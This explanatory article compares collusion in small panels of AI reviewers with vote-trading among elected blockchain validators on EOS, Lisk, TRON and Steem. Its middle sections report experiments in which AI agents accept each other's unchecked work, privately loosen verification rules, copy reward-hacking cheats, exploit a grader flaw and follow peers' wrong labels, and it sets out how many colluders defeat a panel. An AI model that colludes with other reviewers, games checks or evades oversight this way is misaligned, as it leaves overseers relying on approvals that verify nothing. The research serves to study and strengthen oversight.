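# Collusion in small panels of AI overseers: what delegated proof-of-stake blockchains show

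## AI oversight panels and elected validator committees

An AI oversight panel is a small group of AI models, or of operators running them, that combines its members' verdicts to decide whether to accept another system's work. That work might be a diagnosis, a database query or an AI agent's proposed action. Developers build panels because AI systems produce far more than people can check, and because a single judge model applies its own biases to every case. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of the field, reports that single judges tend to favour long answers and answers phrased like their own, and that GPT-4 has given high rankings to a nonsense reply written in a persuasive style.

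Adding members dilutes such biases, but the members could then collude against whoever relies on them. AI panels are only a few years old, but small elected committees have held comparable power over public blockchains since the mid-2010s, under a design called delegated proof-of-stake. Some of those committees developed cartels, lasting groups of members who keep one another in office or decide together.

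### Panels of AI models

In the simplest panels, several models judge the same output without seeing each other's verdicts, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts. In other designs, models respond to each other's judgments. In CourtEval, one of the systems in Yu's review, one model scores an output, another attacks the score as a prosecutor would, another defends the output, and the scorer then revises its score. A panel can also consist of separate operators who each run a model. In GenLayer, a blockchain project for contracts that can process ordinary language, validators connected to different language models check one another's work.

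These arrangements differ in who could coordinate with whom. Models that vote blind have no channel to communicate when they vote, while debating models read each other's arguments. Operators are people or companies, and they can talk outside the system.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the company Cohere, introduced an early documented panel, the Panel of large language model (LLM) evaluators. It used three fairly small models from three developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model scored answers independently, and the panel decided between "correct" and "incorrect" by vote and averaged scores given from 1 to 5. The paper compared the panel with GPT-4, then the usual choice of single judge.

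Verga and colleagues compared the panel and GPT-4 with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect. On one set of factual questions the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 scored 0.627. The panel led by smaller margins on two other sets, though Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on one of them. The panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much to run as GPT-4. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725, so its instructions explain part of the gap. A stronger reason to mix developers is that, in one test, each model under evaluation received its most generous marks from itself.

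Those models are long out of date, but the design has spread. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a test of ten models on 300 patient records. The test required more than 10,000 scores, too many for the available doctors, so Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored everything blind and the researchers averaged their scores. The three models generally agreed well with 300 scores from expert panels, but were consistently stricter.

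The panels in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) decided which database queries to accept, whereas the jury above only measured quality. Ullah and Serwadda ranked 15 open models by skill at writing these queries, kept the best six, and formed all 63 possible committees of one to six members. A committee accepted a query only if every member judged it correct. Small committees of strong models let through fewer wrong queries while still passing many good ones, though results depended heavily on which models were on the committee.

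### Delegated proof-of-stake, step by step

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. New transactions are added in batches called blocks, and the computers need a procedure for choosing who adds the next one. On Bitcoin, they compete for the right by using computing power. Under delegated proof-of-stake, coin holders elect a small committee whose members take turns, which is faster because few machines need to agree. According to *Centralized Decentralization* (Jeong, 2023), a lecture on the economics of this design, Daniel Larimer invented it in 2014 and the BitShares blockchain was the first to use it. Committee members are generally called block producers, though they are called "witnesses" on Steem, "delegates" on Lisk and "super representatives" on TRON.

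Li, Palanisamy and colleagues (2023), in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?*, divide the process into staking, voting and governing.

A holder first stakes coins by locking them and receives voting weight in proportion. Most chains then keep the coins locked for a few days to several weeks. On TRON, one coin gives one vote. On EOS, the weight of a newly cast vote doubles every year per coin, so old votes lose influence relative to new ones unless their owners cast them again.

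Next, the holder votes for candidates. On Steem and EOS, the holder may instead assign the stake to a proxy, an account that votes with other people's stake. Both chains use approval voting, so every vote carries the holder's full stake, and backing another candidate doesn't reduce the support given to the first. Someone with 40 units who backs two candidates gives each of them 40. TRON uses cumulative voting, so the same holder must divide the 40 units between the two. If each holder backs 30 candidates, the EOS holder gives 1,200 units of support in total and the TRON holder gives 40.

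The software repeatedly ranks candidates by support and seats the highest-ranked. EOS recounts votes every 126 seconds, although EOS Network's *Consensus Protocol* states that the rankings seldom change in practice. TRON recounts votes every six hours.

Members then produce blocks in a fixed order. TRON's *Consensus and DPoS* describes a system in which each of the 27 members has a three-second slot, so a full round normally takes 81 seconds. The scheduled member gathers waiting transactions, executes them, signs the resulting block and sends it out. The other computers on the network check the signature and run the transactions again. If a member misses its turn, the slot stays empty. A block becomes final once 19 different members have each produced a block at that height or above, which means most of the other members have built on it. The producer earns 8 TRX (TRON's coin) per block,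 and another 128 TRX goes to the 127 highest-ranked candidates and their voters.

The committee also changes the rules. Depending on the chain, members can alter their own pay, blacklist accounts or reverse confirmed transactions. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues recount that in November 2018, 16 of the 21 EOS producers approved replacing an account's private key, the secret that controls its coins, to settle a dispute over who owned the account. On Steem, a member approves a change by running the new version of the software. On TRON, according to TRON's *Committee & proposals*, members have about three days to add or withdraw an approval but cannot vote "no", and the software counts the approvals of sitting members when that period ends.

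The later arguments about cartels depend on the committee's size (n), the number of approvals a decision needs (k) and the number of votes each holder may cast (v).

| Chain | n | k | v | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steem | 20 | 17 | 30 | approval |
| EOS | 21 | 15 | 30 | approval |
| TRON | 27 | 19 | 30 | cumulative |
| Lisk, before its reform | 101 | 68 | 101 | approval |

Steem also has a twenty-first seat, which rotates among candidates outside the top 20, and whoever holds it can give one of the 17 approvals. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues give 19 as the number needed to pass a rule change on TRON, as does Jeong, but according to TRON's documentation a rule change needs 18 and making a block final needs 19. Jeong also lists TRON's v as 1, presumably because a holder who must split a stake can use it only once.

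### Collusion, correlated error and outside capture

Collusion here means only panel members acting together for a shared end, against the rule they should follow or the person or body they should serve, since a panel can reach a bad verdict without any conspiracy. Before its reform, Lisk let each holder vote for up to 101 delegates, with full weight behind every vote. Lisk acknowledged in *3 New DPoS LIPs* that this gave delegates a strong incentive to form coalitions and vote for each other.

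Panel members can make correlated errors without cooperating, because they are alike. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that the right-or-wrong judgments of 32 model judges on three language tasks were worth only about two independent votes.

In outside capture, a non-member gains control of the seats. TRON's founder did this to Steem in March 2020, replacing every elected witness within an hour with accounts he controlled. The displaced witnesses had not conspired with him, and the new accounts did not collude in any useful sense, since one person decided for all of them.

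Replacing similar models with dissimilar ones should reduce shared mistakes, but it does not protect against dissimilar members who all gain from the same bad verdict. It also would not have helped Steem, where the weak point was the right to choose who filled the seats.

### How many members it takes

Suppose a committee needs k approvals to pass a proposal, and c of its members collude while the rest vote correctly. Those other members will reject a bad proposal, so the colluders can pass it only if c is at least k.

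Colluding members can block a good proposal once c reaches n − k + 1, because the remaining n − c members, who approve it, then fall short of the k approvals needed.

On EOS, 15 colluding producers can pass anything within the committee's power, and 7 can stop everything. On Lisk, the numbers were 68 and 34. On TRON, 19 can finalise a block and 9 can prevent it, while a rule change takes 18 to pass and 10 to stop. Steem has the widest gap relative to its size. Passing a measure there takes 17 witnesses, but 4 of the 20 elected witnesses can stop it, or 5 if the rotating seat is counted.

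If a panel of n models needs k approvals to pass an output, k members must collude to pass a bad output and n − k + 1 can block a good one. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising k by one makes corrupt approval harder by one member and corrupt refusal easier by one. In a panel of five that requires unanimity, five must collude to pass a bad output, but one can block a good one. A simple majority puts both figures at three, and no other approval threshold can raise both. The 2025 paper *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* proposes a stricter rule from fault-tolerant computer engineering, under which three of four AI modules must agree. It would then take three bad modules to pass a bad output and two to block a good one, so a single bad module could do neither.

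How many colluding members it takes to defeat a panel depends on which mistake does the damage. Ullah and Serwadda required a unanimous vote to approve a query because a wrong query that gets through can silently corrupt an analysis, whereas a good query that the panel refuses only goes to a human reviewer. A single model that blocked good queries would be a nuisance. But if the panel votes on whether to raise an alarm about a misbehaving system, a unanimity rule would let one colluding member block the alarm. Whether a voting rule is strict or lenient therefore depends on what a yes vote triggers.

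Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, put this trade-off into a formula for members who err without colluding. If A_G is the share of good proposals that the committee accepts and A_B the share of bad ones, the expected loss is

(1 − A_G) + κ · A_B,

where κ (kappa, unrelated to Cohen's measure) is the ratio of bad proposals to good ones, multiplied by the cost of a wrong approval relative to a wrong refusal. As κ rises, the best k stays the same or goes up. Li and Hai tested the idea on 174,384 votes by 28 models, which approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. Taking a majority as the rule gave a loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing k to suit the costs cut it to 52.50, and allowing for the models' shared errors brought it to 50.77.

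The pass-or-block count is an upper limit on the number of colluders needed, because it assumes that honest members make no mistakes. Correlated errors can lower that number. If five honest members of a 21-seat committee wrongly approve a proposal that needs 15 approvals, ten colluders are enough to pass it. Panels that average scores have no such threshold, and each member can shift the result. On a scale from 1 to 5, one judge out of three can shift the average by up to 1⅓ points.

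### Matching the parts

The comparison between the two kinds of body rests on four parts.

| Part | Validator committee | AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | a block producer's place | a model's or operator's place |
| Selection | coin holders' votes, weighted by stake | usually the developer's choice of models |
| Pay | block and voter rewards | operators' fees; for a model, at most the reward in its training |
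| Decision | accepting a block or changing a rule | accepting or rejecting an output |

GenLayer is both an AI panel and an elected validator committee. Under its delegated proof-of-stake system, users stake coins behind the validators they prefer, and those validators rely on language models to reach their verdicts. David Riudor, a founding member, said in DefiLlama's *A conversation with David Riudor, founding member of GenLayer* that operators earn rewards for accurate decisions and pay penalties for incorrect ones. In GenLayer, the seats, selection, pay and decisions of an AI panel correspond directly to those of a validator committee. The match is weaker for a panel like Cohere's, especially on selection and pay, because a research team picked the three models and none of them earned anything.

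Elected validator committees are useful to study because blockchains keep a public record of votes. A holder's vote for a candidate is a transaction on the ledger, as is a member's approval of a proposal on TRON, and anyone can look these up years later. Researchers can therefore reconstruct who supported whom on a given date and compare that with who held a seat, what the seat paid and which proposals passed. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues used such data to study voters on EOS, Steem and TRON. An AI panel's votes are usually kept in its developer's private logs, and many of the panels in the research literature existed only for the length of an experiment. Alliances between members who deal with each other repeatedly can take months or years to form, and the blockchain committees have run continuously for long enough for researchers to observe them forming.

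## How AI reviewers come to approve each other's work

AI panels have no public voting record like the blockchains', so most evidence on how AI reviewers fail together comes from experiments. Researchers have found three ways bad work gets accepted. Reviewers can learn that they benefit from accepting each other's work. Agents can copy a cheat after seeing another agent get away with it. And models that never communicate can make the same mistake because they are alike.

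### Mutual acceptance

Shi, Zhang and Yang, in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), had pairs of AI agents check each other's work over ten episodes. In each episode, both agents complete a task, such as looking for a bug in some code, while software keeps a raw log of everything their tools do. The agents exchange messages, and then each accepts or rejects the other's work. Their instructions allow an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete log, without cuts or summaries. But a log typically runs to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, and an agent can send only five messages of 200 characters each. The complete log therefore never arrives, and an agent that follows the rule must reject the other's work.

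The scoring rewards the opposite of what the rule requires. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on the other's work is accurate, and 10 more if the other's verdict on its own work is accurate. Two agents that do good work get 20 points each if they accept each other's work and nothing if they follow the rule. After each episode, the agents learn their scores and which verdicts were wrong. Each then writes itself a private note, and both remember all earlier episodes.

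Shi and colleagues count an episode as collusive if both agents accept without the log. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which reused the game and analysed its published records, reports that 94% of the original runs, across ten models, contained at least one such episode. None occurred in the first episode, before the agents had any feedback. A run counts towards the 94% even if only one of its ten episodes was collusive, so the share of collusive episodes is more informative. On ten of the task sequences, that share ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Skill at the tasks did not prevent collusion. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 91.5%, and colluded in 82% of episodes.

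An agent earns more points for its own verdict by blindly accepting another agent's work than by blindly rejecting it, provided the work is more likely to be right than wrong. If p is the probability that the work is correct, accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Luo and colleagues studied most closely, solved about 87% of its tasks, so accepting its work would earn about 8.7 points on average and rejecting it about 1.3. The gap widens as agents get better at their work, because a reviewer that obediently rejects is then wrong more often.

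A penalty for bad approvals helps only if it is large. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong rejection costs 1, and a wrong acceptance costs 1 + λ. Blind acceptance still pays unless λ is at least

(4p − 2) / (1 − p).

This is about 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95. GenLayer's operators, whose pay depends on accuracy, may face a similar calculation. If nearly everything they review is sound, an operator who approves without checking will still be right nearly every time.

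Sometimes the agents openly agreed to collude. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), which used a version of the game with three models and only two rounds of messages, quotes a Gemini agent's proposal: "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". Open agreements started 9 of the 45 cases Cahyono examined. Cahyono attributed the other 36 to an agent privately relaxing the rule.

The private notes show this happening. In one run, an agent that had obeyed the rule and lost points for it wrote "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted. Of 100 Qwen3.6 agents in the original records, 98 wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting after 64% of such notes and 11% of other notes.

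An open agreement is clearly collusion, but private relaxation is harder to classify, since each agent may simply be learning from its own score. Luo and colleagues paired an ordinary Qwen agent with one they had trained to follow the rule, which rejected nearly every time. The ordinary agent still accepted without the log in 69% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was another ordinary agent, so it evidently didn't need its partner to approve in return. Much of what the game counts as collusion therefore looks like two reviewers separately learning to approve too easily. Anyone relying on the pair is no better off, because they still receive two approvals from reviewers who haven't checked the evidence.

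### The objection that the rule was impossible

A critic could say that the game is unfair because the agents are told to maximise their score while following a rule that makes a good score impossible. The work is also usually correct, so accepting it based on a decent summary is hardly reckless. Cahyono accepts much of this and calls the start of collusion a reasonable adaptation, but regards its persistence as a problem.

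Two of Cahyono's tests weaken the objection. In one, 45 pairs played ten episodes under the same impossible rule but with no reward, and none colluded, so the rule did not cause breaches without the reward. In the other, Cahyono stopped the reward after collusion had formed and told the agents so. Both agents still accepted in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Colluders also kept accepting unverified work after Cahyono replaced their partners.

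A third test supports the critic, because agents that had colluded went back to checking once they could follow the rule. Cahyono lifted the message limit, told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faulty work. Agents with a history of colluding accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, and agents with no such history never accepted it.

The results from Luo and colleagues are less reassuring. In a version of the game where the log could be sent from the start, untrained Qwen accepted work without a complete log in 47.5% of its verdicts. The figure falls to 35% if logs that arrived in full but in a slightly altered format are counted as complete. Across both versions, the model rejected only a quarter of the defective work. Luo's and Cahyono's experiments used different models, and Cahyono's agents had just read a notice about the change, which may have prompted them to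 look. Making the rule possible to follow seems to remove much of the problem, but not reliably all of it.

Changing what earns the reward had a larger effect. Luo and colleagues retrained Qwen so that a right verdict based on the full log earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. Without the log, rejecting earned nothing and accepting lost 1 point, whether or not the work was correct. The trained agents then played the original game with its original scoring and discouraging feedback. On the ten task sequences held back for testing, collusion fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, and the share of defective work rejected across both versions rose from 25% to 70%. The agents did their own tasks about as well as before. This kind of training requires a way to confirm that the evidence arrived, and the agents must not control it. It would not suit a panel whose members must use judgment to decide what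 counts as evidence.

### Imitation

Agents can also learn from what happens to others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how agents pick up reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, an honest option that the agents in Shi's game lacked. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

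In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the automated check had accepted each submission. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. When the record showed no accepted cheat, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, along with 17% of gpt-5.6-terra agents and 9% of gpt-4.1 agents. A single accepted cheat raised those shares to 96%, 58% and 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

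The agents seem to have taken from the record both a method that worked and permission to use it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying by gpt-5.6-luna fell from 96% to 68%. So the permission mattered, but most agents still used the method. After a teammate warned the group about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82% if the record marked it as accepted.

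In these experiments workers copied other workers, so the results show more about how the effects of a bad approval spread than about how a reviewer comes to give one. Vaid added an AI reviewer to one experiment, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats, nearly always labeled "rejected", went on to cheat. A panel that publishes its verdicts alongside the work may therefore spread a method of cheating even when it rejects the work that used it.

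The habit of cheating carried over only weakly to new agents. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. All the experiments used programming problems with one bad test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

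In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found that cheating spread between agents, but in their tests Claude Opus 4.7 copied it often and GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. Vaid found that OpenAI's models copied cheating and a newer Claude refused, so a developer cannot yet avoid the problem by choosing a particular supplier.

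In *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which agents began cheating without the researchers planting an example. Paglieri and colleagues gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro and told them not to bypass the automated grader. Every proof the grader accepted went into a library that all the agents could read. After about an hour, with 37 problems solved, one agent found a flaw in the grader. Within 27 minutes, the agents had used the flaw to get solutions to the other 34 accepted.

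Of the agents, 14% used the exploit, 9% readily and 5% after hesitating. Some had watched bogus proofs pass and concluded that the threatened penalty was a bluff. Others gave in because solved problems disappeared from the pool, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. Another 24% refused and reported the exploit, and 62% never noticed it. The objectors outnumbered the cheats, but they could not dispute a proof or remove it from the library, and nobody was monitoring the complaints channel. These shares come from one run and might be quite different in another swarm. The grader was also a single program rather than a panel. Still, honest members of a panel would be just as helpless if its rules gave them no way to halt or reopen a decision.

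*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) gives direct evidence that AI reviewers copy other reviewers. Six models judged items from six safety datasets alone, then judged them again after receiving either a peer's message with the wrong label or no message. The average reviewer's false-alarm rate was 56.5% without the message and 87.5% with it. The false-alarm rate of the panel's majority vote rose from 43% to 100%. Most of the mistakes were harmless items flagged as harmful, so the experiment is weak evidence that a peer could persuade a panel to approve something harmful. Blind voting would have prevented the copying because the reviewers would not have seen the message.

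### Likeness

Blind voting is no help when models make the same mistake independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

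Later measurements on newer models gave similar results. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones), and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

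Hard questions could cause this pattern even among models with little in common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested that explanation with nine judges from seven model families, using questions that had each been answered by 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. Difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained between 7% and 14% of that gap. This measure would miss any questions that are hard for models but easy for people, though those would reflect a weakness the models share.

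Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what this does to a pair of reviewers. They use the term "false agreement" for cases where both accept the same false claim. If the reviewers wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

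If two reviewers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept the same 1% of false claims. That share would rise to 5.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

Mixing model families, the obvious remedy, helped little in their tests of 15 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, false agreement rose slightly. False agreement depends about as much on each reviewer's own error rate as on the correlation, and a less similar partner may also make more errors. Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off. The errors of leading models and small open-weight models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, but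 the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

Likeness also affects whose work a judge approves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. They measured the similarity of two models as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

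where expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is deserved, since a good judge will resemble a good model, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

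Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolated the family effect in *Who Judges Matters* by holding the candidate fixed and changing the judge. In four older open-weight model families, candidates received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of their own family than from judges of other families. Familiar wording may be part of the reason, because the judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and controlling for this removed 61% of the effect.

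None of this is collusion, because the judges had no agreement and gained nothing from each other's success. They seem to be biased even when they don't know whose work they are marking. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of that bias.

Shared errors can nevertheless have the same effect on a verdict as collusion. Suppose a panel of three must approve outputs unanimously, and each member accepts one bad output in ten. One bad output in a thousand gets through if their errors are independent, but one in ten does if their errors are identical, just as if two members had secretly agreed to copy the third.

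Colluding reviewers can choose which bad outputs to pass, whereas shared errors occur wherever the models happen to be weak. An outsider who discovers a shared weakness could still exploit it to fool every member at once. The panel is most likely to miss errors when it reviews a model similar to its members, because a judge will pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues saw this in judges that overrated weaker models, especially models from the same company as the judge.

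A developer cannot tell from unanimous approvals alone whether a panel's models are colluding or share a blind spot. The developer could learn more by giving the same cases to fresh copies of the models that have no shared history and receive no messages from each other. In Cahyono's game, wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case. Models with a shared blind spot would still accept the same bad work.

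## Vote-trading among block producers on EOS and Lisk

The AI reviewers in those experiments could approve each other's work, but they had no say in who stayed on as a reviewer. Block producers do influence who keeps a seat, because they own coins that carry votes and can vote for themselves or for their competitors. Two producers trade votes when each votes for the other on the understanding that the other will do the same. How much they gain depends largely on the voting rule.

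### The arithmetic

Suppose ten candidates each hold 1% of the stake and nobody else votes for them. If each votes only for itself, each has 1% support. Under approval voting, each can also back the other nine with its full stake, which gives all ten 10% support. They then rank above a rival who holds 5% of the stake and gets no votes but its own.

If each coin counts only once, the gain disappears. A candidate that uses half its coins to vote for a partner loses half its own support, and recovers it only if the partner does the same. The ten allies together have only 10% to divide among themselves, so an even trade leaves each with 1%. In general, m allies with a stake of s each can all receive m × s in support under approval voting, but only s when each coin counts once.

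Alliances can still be useful under the stricter rule. If a seat takes 2%, the ten could put all their coins behind five members and get them elected. The five without seats would want something in return, such as a share of the winners' pay. Under approval voting, nobody has to give up a seat as long as there are enough for the whole group.

Vote-trading deals can last, although game theory gives one reason to expect them to collapse. Clark (2019), in *Understanding scalability in distributed ledger technology*, a master's dissertation at the University of Cape Town, compares them to the prisoner's dilemma, in which partners do well by cooperating but each does better by betraying the other. A producer could win votes from the public by exposing the deal, but Clark points out that this works only if the public holds enough stake to vote the others out. Traders on EOS can also punish betrayal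 easily, because votes are public and recounts are frequent. A producer that quietly dropped a partner could lose that partner's vote within minutes.

### The Huobi spreadsheet

In late September 2018, less than four months after EOS launched, a Twitter account called Maple Leaf Capital posted screenshots of what it described as an internal spreadsheet from Huobi, a large cryptocurrency exchange that at the time also held one of the 21 EOS seats. Huobi ranked third among the producers and earned 833 EOS a day, then worth about $4,700 (Canellis, 2018, *EOS community in meltdown over allegations of voting corruption*).

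The posts, which CryptoGlobe (2018) quoted, alleged that Huobi and many other producers voted for each other to secure their seats, and that Huobi took payment in EOS for some of its votes.

*I'm Shocked, Shocked To Find Collusion Going On* (2018), a post on DSHR's Blog, quotes a news report that attributes a spreadsheet titled "Huobi Pool Node Account Data 20180911" to a Huobi employee. For each of three dates, the spreadsheet lists how many million votes Huobi gave each producer and received from it. It shows Huobi voting for 20 other producers, 16 of which voted for Huobi in return.

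According to CriptoNoticias (2018), Huobi denied the accusations in a statement on 1 October, saying it had no financial dealings with the producers on the list, but had not yet disputed that the file was genuine. CoinDesk's *Vote Buying Scandal Stokes Fears of EOS Governance Failure* reported that nobody could verify the claims or establish where the data came from.

Block.one, the company that created the EOS software, published its own response the same day. In *Statement*, its chief executive, Blumer (2018), referred to "unverified claims regarding irregular block producer voting" and to the denials. He added that Block.one might vote alongside other holders to protect the integrity of the elections.

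Block.one had enough coins to make that a serious threat. It had received 10% of the initial supply, which made it the holder best placed to break up an alliance, and in June 2018 it announced that it would soon begin voting. Yet in Clark's data from February 2019, its account held 90 million staked coins and had voted for no one, when all the coins used for voting came to 258 million. CoinDesk's *Everyone's Worst Fears About EOS Are Proving True* reported in September 2019 that the company still had not cast its first vote.

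Even if the spreadsheet is accurate, it proves only that producers voted for each other. An honest producer benefits when competent colleagues are elected, and those colleagues may think well of it too. Kevin Rose of EOS New York, another producer, accepted this when he spoke to CoinDesk, but he objected to vote trading and profit sharing that "compromise an organization's ability to remain independent".

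The more credible candidates there were, the more suspicious it is that 16 of the 20 producers Huobi voted for also voted for Huobi. Clark puts the number of serious candidates at about 100. If each producer had picked 30 of those at random, about 6 of the 20 would have voted for Huobi by chance. But if they had all picked from the same 40 well-known names, about 15 would have. Producers who share a language and a business community could easily have had such a short list.

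It was also unclear whether a trade would have broken any rule. The interim EOS constitution banned giving or accepting anything of value for a vote, but EOS holders never ratified it. The user agreement that producers approved in April 2019 did not mention vote-buying.

### Searching the voting record

In *Understanding the Decentralization of DPoS* (2022), Liu, Zheng and colleagues replayed the transactions in 135 million EOS blocks, covering June 2018 to August 2020, to recover each account's votes and their weight. They then looked for groups that voted alike or voted for each other.

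They found that a small number of accounts decided the elections. Only 84,668 of the 1.74 million accounts that had staked coins, or 4.9%, had ever voted. The richest 5% of voters held more than 95% of the voters' stake, and the top 10% of candidates received more than 95% of the voting weight. Clark's snapshot shows similar concentration, with 35 accounts casting half of all votes. A producer looking for votes therefore needed to seek support from the holders of only a few dozen accounts.

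Proxies concentrated the votes further. Just under half of the voters in Liu's data had voted through a proxy, and after May 2019 proxies controlled nearly 70% of the voting weight. Only 924 accounts had ever served as proxies. Proxies can help small holders, who rarely have time to research dozens of candidates, but a producer that runs a popular proxy can trade far more votes than its own coins would give it.

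Voters also used their extra votes freely, as one would expect when they give up nothing by casting another. In Clark's snapshot, 79% of the coins used for voting backed 20 or more candidates, though many small accounts voted for just one.

#### Accounts that vote alike

Liu and colleagues first looked for voters with nearly the same lists of candidates. They recorded every voter's choices at the end of each month and compared them using Jaccard similarity, the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They grouped voters whose similarity was at least 0.9. In any one month, two full lists of 30 reach that level only if they share at least 29 names.

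This search found 88 groups containing 293 accounts among 2,723 of the richest voters. Members of the largest groups chose the same candidates and changed their votes at almost the same times. In most groups, one account had created most of the members. The same search among proxies found 35 groups containing 162 proxies, and in 17 of them, one account had created every member. One account had created 53 proxies that all voted for the same single candidate.

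Many of these groups are probably one owner with several accounts. That is a problem for voters who believe they are choosing between independent proxies, but it is not collusion, because only one party is involved.

Clark grouped producers by who voted for them. The analysis covered the 200 largest voters, who cast about 80% of all votes, and the 96 producers they supported. The distance between two producers was the share of those 200 voters who backed one but not the other. Two standard clustering methods both separated out a group of producers with very similar supporters. This group included Huobi and several others named in the spreadsheet. Another eight producers all had exactly the same supporters.

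Clark concluded that collusion was likely but not certain, because nobody knows who owns the accounts. The distance measure also calls for caution, because it treats two producers as more alike for every voter who backed neither. Two obscure producers, each backed by a different single voter, would differ on only 2 of the 200 voters and so look almost identical, even though they share no supporters and their Jaccard similarity is zero.

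A shared set of supporters is also a poor guide to how good the producers are. The group around Huobi included Attic Lab, a Ukrainian company that, CoinDesk later reported, had consistently ranked first in a test of producers' computing speed. Huobi itself and the exchange Bitfinex, also in the group, had recently scored among the lowest.

#### Accounts that vote for each other

Similar votes need not be mutual, so Liu and colleagues also searched for votes that went both ways within seven days. They distinguished three patterns:

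- In the linear pattern, two accounts vote for each other directly.
- In the triangular pattern, one votes directly and the other votes through a proxy.
- In the figure-eight pattern, both vote through proxies.

Direct exchanges took place mainly between well-known producers in June 2018, the month EOS launched. The triangular pattern peaked in May 2019, largely because four accounts supported one another through three proxies. The figure-eight pattern was the most common. Its highest peak, in October 2018, seemed innocent because two producers had jointly organised one proxy, which voted for both of them. A second peak, in May 2019, looked more like an alliance, with 17 accounts linked by mutual votes that formed 26 triangles.

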